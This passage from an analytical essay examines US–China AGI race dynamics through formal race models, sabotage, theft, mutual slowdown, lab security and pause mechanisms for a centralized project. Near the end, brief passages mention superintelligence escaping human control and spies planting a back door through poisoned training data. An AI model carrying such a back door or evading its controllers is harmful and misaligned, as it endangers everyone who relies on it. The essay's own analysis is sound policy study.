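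Whether the allies could reduce it enough depends on their power over the project. Belfield expects the United States to have the final say, although allies could object or leave. The threat to leave would be serious while the project needed their machines and money, but perhaps not after it had AGI. The allies' influence might be weakest when China most needed them to use it. MacAskill's kill switches would last longer, and they give China a better reason than consultation alone to prefer an allied project.

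An allied consortium is therefore likely to provoke China less only if China can see that the allies are able to stop the project.

### Admitting China but not Russia

Russia could end up worse off if China joined an AGI consortium. A worldwide project like MAGIC would stop Chinese companies from training the models that Russian developers download. Moscow might also fear that Beijing would no longer support it against Washington once the two leading countries began working together.

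Admitting China would probably make Russia more afraid, but it would also make an attack riskier for Russia. Sabotaging a joint project would harm China as well as the United States, and Russia has depended heavily on Chinese trade since it invaded Ukraine. China has little interest in having a frightened nuclear power on its border, so it might also persuade the consortium to give Russia some benefits.

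The consortium could offer Russia a guaranteed share and assurances without making it a member. Under MacAskill's plan, Russia would easily meet the limit on training runs, since it has few advanced chips. It would have more trouble with the rule against attacking members. The parcel firebombs that Western officials blame on Russia went off in Britain and Germany, two of the proposed founders. Unless the members agreed to overlook such attacks, Russia would not start in good standing, so it would have nothing to lose from further sabotage.

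Russia might do better by demanding a seat on the governing council. The agreement for a halt would let the United States and China later admit countries with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development." Russia's main leverage is its ability to do damage. Admitting Russia might make the arrangement safer, but other countries could conclude that threatening the project is a good way to join it.

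## What each response does to safety

Each response open to an excluded power changes how cautious the leading project can be. Formal models of technology races, in which developers trade safety for speed, are one way to work out these effects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest such model.

### Safety, speed and enmity

In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.4, its AI has a 40 per cent chance of working and a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

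A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds someone else winning. At an enmity of 1, it therefore values a rival's success at 0, the same as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by dropping its own to just under 0.1. That would give it almost a 10 per cent chance of success, which beats the zero it gets from losing. If the leader chooses 0.4, the runner-up could win only by giving up safety completely, which would also be worth zero, so it has no reason to try. The general rule is:

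leader's safety = capability gap / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

| Situation | Gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A counterproject halves the gap | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Inclusion halves enmity | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Inclusion halves both | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |

The last row shows a risk for anyone designing a consortium. Sharing knowledge with China might make it less hostile but would also bring it closer to AGI. If China then kept racing on its own, the two effects could cancel out.

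Having fewer teams also lowers the risk. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 83 per cent with five teams and 67 per cent with two. So if four American companies merged and China were the only other racer, the risk would fall, but most of it would remain. The formula doesn't account for the merged team's pooled chips, so the benefit may be larger.

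These percentages are not forecasts. The real risk may be lower, because in the model the smallest lead guarantees victory, and *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter this much.

### What racers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find, to their own surprise, that information makes the race more dangerous, because teams that know they are close in capability cut their precautions to almost nothing. With two teams and the same assumptions as before, the average risk is 50 per cent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 per cent if every team knows every team's capability.

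Emery-Xu and colleagues find that countries compete less when they learn they are far apart in the race, but have more reason to compete when they learn they are close. Opening a central project to Chinese inspectors might therefore reduce competition if the American lead was large and increase it if the lead was small.

A country that is behind may also be more reckless than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can either deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A laggard waits if it is far behind or not very hostile, but a hostile laggard that is fairly close cuts corners because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, the opposite of what the earlier model implies.

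*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a 2026 paper, reports a similar tendency, though the experiment's participants were not governments. If the tendency holds for China, a moderately successful counterproject might be more dangerous than a weak one or one that caught up.

### Counting the months

*Racing to the Precipice* does not model time, so sabotage, theft and a counterproject all have the same effect in it: they shrink the gap between projects. Counting months distinguishes sabotage from the other two, because only sabotage also delays AGI.

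Suppose American companies working separately could reach AGI in month 36 and China in month 45. Pooling the companies' chips brings the American date forward to month 32. Each of the last four rows adds one response to the pooled project. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Leader could finish | Rival could finish | Lead time | Change in earliest AGI date after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
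| Separate companies | month 36 | month 45 | 9 months | |
| Pooled project, no response | month 32 | month 45 | 13 months | |
| Counterproject gains 8 months | month 32 | month 37 | 5 months | none |
| Theft of the models | month 32 | month 33 | 1 month | none |
| Sabotage delays the leader by 6 months | month 38 | month 45 | 7 months | 6 months later |
| Both sides slow down by 12 months | month 44 | month 57 | 13 months | 12 months later |

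The date when the rival would reach AGI matters as much as the leader's, because the leader's restraint can delay AGI only until then. A counterproject moves the rival's date from month 45 to month 37, and theft moves it to month 33, while sabotage leaves it unchanged. Sabotage therefore delays AGI by the full six months only if the American project would have rushed. If the project would have spent its whole lead on safety work anyway, sabotage adds no time and replaces six months of testing with six months of repairs.

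Sabotage could plausibly delay a project by six months. A former special forces operator who inspected a data centre for *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) judged that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. But that estimate was for one site, and a project with spare capacity elsewhere would lose less time.

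Whether the lost months matter depends on how long it takes to make AGI safe. If it takes 11 months, pooling gives the United States enough time, as long as China does nothing or agrees to slow down. If it takes 8 months, the original 9-month lead was already enough, and a merger that provokes a counterproject makes everyone less safe.

This comparison is a little unfair to centralization. The nine-month lead is over China, but the leading American company might be only one month ahead of the next one and would be unwilling to pause for longer than that. A central project could use the full nine months, as could separate companies if a law made them all pause together.

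China could also combine responses. A counterproject and sabotage together would put China one month ahead, and theft followed by sabotage would put it five months ahead. Some of the security specialists whom Harris and Harris interviewed thought the latter sequence was the most likely outcome even without a central project.

### Slowing down together

A mutual slowdown is the only response in the table that keeps the whole lead and adds calendar time. The idea became more prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so safety research can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the heads of other American AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to build the necessary tools.

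The economists Fudenberg and Koh study when two competing developers would voluntarily slow down. In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and developers create a shared risk of disaster whenever the most capable system gets ahead of that research. They wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Suppose profits grow by 20 per cent a year if both developers go at full speed, and safety research advances at half that speed. If they both slow down to match it, profits grow by 10 per cent a year and there is no danger. If racing carried a constant risk of disaster above about 10 per cent a year, both would be better off slowing down.

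More generally, racing is the only stable outcome when the risk is low, and pacing is the only one when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can last, and which one does depends largely on what each side expects of the other. A developer that is ahead may race a certain distance beyond what is safe and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Supporters of a central project hope for something like this. But nobody in the model can win a decisive strategic advantage, so the model fits a long commercial contest better than a short race for dominance.

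Secrecy makes pacing harder because a developer that cheats can hide new systems and build a larger lead before the other side reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* finds that information is dangerous, but in its model each team makes a single choice, so teams can use information only to decide how much to risk. Developers that can keep adjusting their speed can also use it to answer restraint with restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the danger is high, each company wants to stop if and only if the other does, and if they cannot observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition.

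National self-interest might also favour stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models governments that choose between pausing completely and racing with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

China would still have reason to object to the slowdown in the table, because it would freeze China 13 months behind. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a possible trade in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If the rewards for being first are high, the trade prevents a race only when the gap between the countries is within a certain range. The United States might therefore have to offer the trade before a central project made the gap too large.

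### Theft and the cost of preventing it

Of the responses in the table, theft damages safety most. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, believe it is already happening. After spending a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, they conclude that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. They argue that the US has no lead to lose until the labs are secure.

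Much of the report's evidence comes from anonymous interviews, and the published version is heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot check it. One former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone find and steal the company's most valuable model weights. The researcher said managers knew about the flaws and left them open for months. The report dates from April 2025, and some companies may have improved since. But *Against racing to AGI* also put most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop a determined major power, and expected no quick way to reach level 5.

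A thief could even end up ahead, because it would have its own discoveries as well as the stolen ones and would have saved the cost of training. The victim could keep some advantage by running the same model on more chips. But guarding the weights would not be enough, because an expert could pass on an important research method in a ten-minute conversation.

For proper protection, Harris and Harris want intense background checks, continuous monitoring of staff and their communications, and new sites far from cities. They admit these measures would slow research and might exclude some of the best people, since many researchers at American laboratories are foreign.

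Security looks worth the delay it causes. If it delayed the American project by 3 months, the project's lead would shrink from 13 months to 10, but without security, theft could cut the lead to 1 month. Security does much less against a counterproject. If a counterproject also gained China 8 months, the well-protected American project would be only 2 months ahead.

The protection also has to come early. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of data centres might be impossible to upgrade. A government that waited until AGI was close would have to choose between using insecure buildings and losing time while it built new ones.

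Everyone Harris and Harris asked said the government could not hide the project either. Intelligence specialists also told them that spreading one AI system over several distant sites would leave the links between the sites too exposed. This conflicts with RAND's advice to disperse data centres. A government might disperse them without relying on such links by keeping a complete spare site, but this would be very expensive.

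Harris and Harris expect Chinese obstruction to include late deliveries. American data centres depend on Chinese transformers and other parts, and a deliberate delay would look like an ordinary shortage.

### Secrecy and the pressure to deploy

Security also has drawbacks besides lost months. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that secrecy prevents the public debate that some dangers require. Societies need time and information to write laws, settle a dispute with China or decide how much power people should hand over to machines. Better engineering is no substitute for this work, and a secret project would give societies little information even if it gained some time.

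The government might learn more. Harris and Harris report that some AI companies do not let their researchers talk to officials, and use their policy teams to filter what the government hears. Officials in charge of a central project could question the researchers directly. But independent scientists and rival companies would lose much of their ability to find mistakes.

A project with military aims might also use its lead for something other than safety. Harris and Harris want it to develop AI that can disrupt rival projects, and to put each new ability to use quickly. This might delay China, but it would leave less time for testing and confirm Chinese fears about the project's purpose. They themselves warn that competition could push the project to deploy systems before anyone knew how to control them.

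Interviews with 12 current or former researchers at leading AI companies suggest that the risk of people losing control of a superintelligence is serious. Typical estimates of its likelihood ranged from 10 to 80 per cent, though such a wide range mostly shows that nobody knows how likely it is.

Sabotage could make this worse, which the table doesn't show. A former Israeli cyber operative told Harris and Harris that the worst outcome would be an American superweapon with a Chinese or Russian back door, which a spy could create by tampering with the training data. The project would finish on time, and the system would appear to work. Rivals who wanted to slow the project might therefore make the finished system more dangerous to everyone, including themselves.

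### Room to pause

A longer lead improves safety only if the project can stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development, but proposes ways to make a government project less dangerous.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop it. A longer halt would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a stop, for example during a diplomatic crisis. Researchers who disagreed with their managers could take their case to a panel anonymously, through a representative.

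The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints: before the main training, after it, before using the model internally, and before giving the model more access or computing power. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that it is safe to continue. A civilian-led board of experts, with legal powers from Congress, could approve the next step only by a large majority. A separate team would estimate the risk so that the technical team did not assess its own work.

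Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a system much more powerful than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. If each of the four checkpoints took two months, they would delay a single model by eight months. A project with a 13-month lead over China would still be ahead after that delay, but one with a 5-month lead would have to skip some checkpoints or let China overtake it.

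Centralization has a safety advantage, because a single American project could set one standard without worrying about domestic competitors. Anthropic's safety policy, as Hastings-Woodhouse describes it, lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor is getting ahead. But the leaders of a single project could still use competition from China as an excuse to lower theirs.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a separate office to track foreign AI programmes, independent of the people building AGI, who might exaggerate the threat to justify going faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought that false beliefs about German progress had made them take greater risks. The office would also prepare for the theft of the model's weights, a Chinese AGI, threats of war, and an attempt by insiders to seize power.

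It would also plan for an American pause. The United States would tell China that it had stopped, show evidence of the danger if possible, and seek a treaty. A national laboratory, perhaps working with other countries, would prepare by developing ways to check compliance. The laboratory could work outside the project's strictest security, since verification methods are much less sensitive than the AI itself.

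### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, even the likely winner's. They begin with the view of people who favour racing and revise it in three steps. The numbers show one country's payoff:

| View | Neither races | Only this country races | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
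| Racing is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning is also worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings extra benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They think racing is more dangerous partly because AI could cause a catastrophe in several unrelated ways. Making AI do what its developers intend would not stop someone from misusing it, prevent a war over it, or keep people from gradually handing it control. Speed also harms safety research, because if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it.

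Theft and sabotage lower the value of winning the race to AGI because they make a large lead hard to get, and a small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. An AI might defeat a rival fifteen steps behind it, but perhaps not one that is only a step behind. An intelligence explosion could create a large lead, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

The argument depends heavily on the final row. In the third row, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Only the extra benefits of cooperation make holding back the better choice, and then only if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than one in three, given these payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and they leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

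They think certainty is unrealistic because each country's behaviour affects the other's. If the United States races, China could decide to race too. Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun and that China could hardly be trying much harder. Chinese companies' open-weight releases fit the first view better.

The better answer from supporters of a central project is that only a country with a large and secure lead can be careful without being overtaken. Harris and Harris argue that this holds even for people who mainly fear losing control of AI, because a longer lead gives researchers more time to develop tools to control it. *Racing to the Precipice* supports them. In its model, with enmity at 1, doubling the gap from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent, exactly as much as halving enmity does.

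But trying to widen the gap may also increase enmity. Suppose the gap is 0.4 and enmity is 0.5, so that the risk is 20 per cent. If a central project raises the gap to 0.6 but makes China twice as hostile, the risk doubles to 40 per cent.

The leader also has to know how large its lead is. If American intelligence could be wrong by four months, a project with an estimated lead of 13 months could count on only nine of them for safety work. If a counterproject cut the estimated lead to five months, the project could count on only one. Inspections that reduced the possible error to one month would give the project three more months for safety work, even if its actual lead stayed the same.
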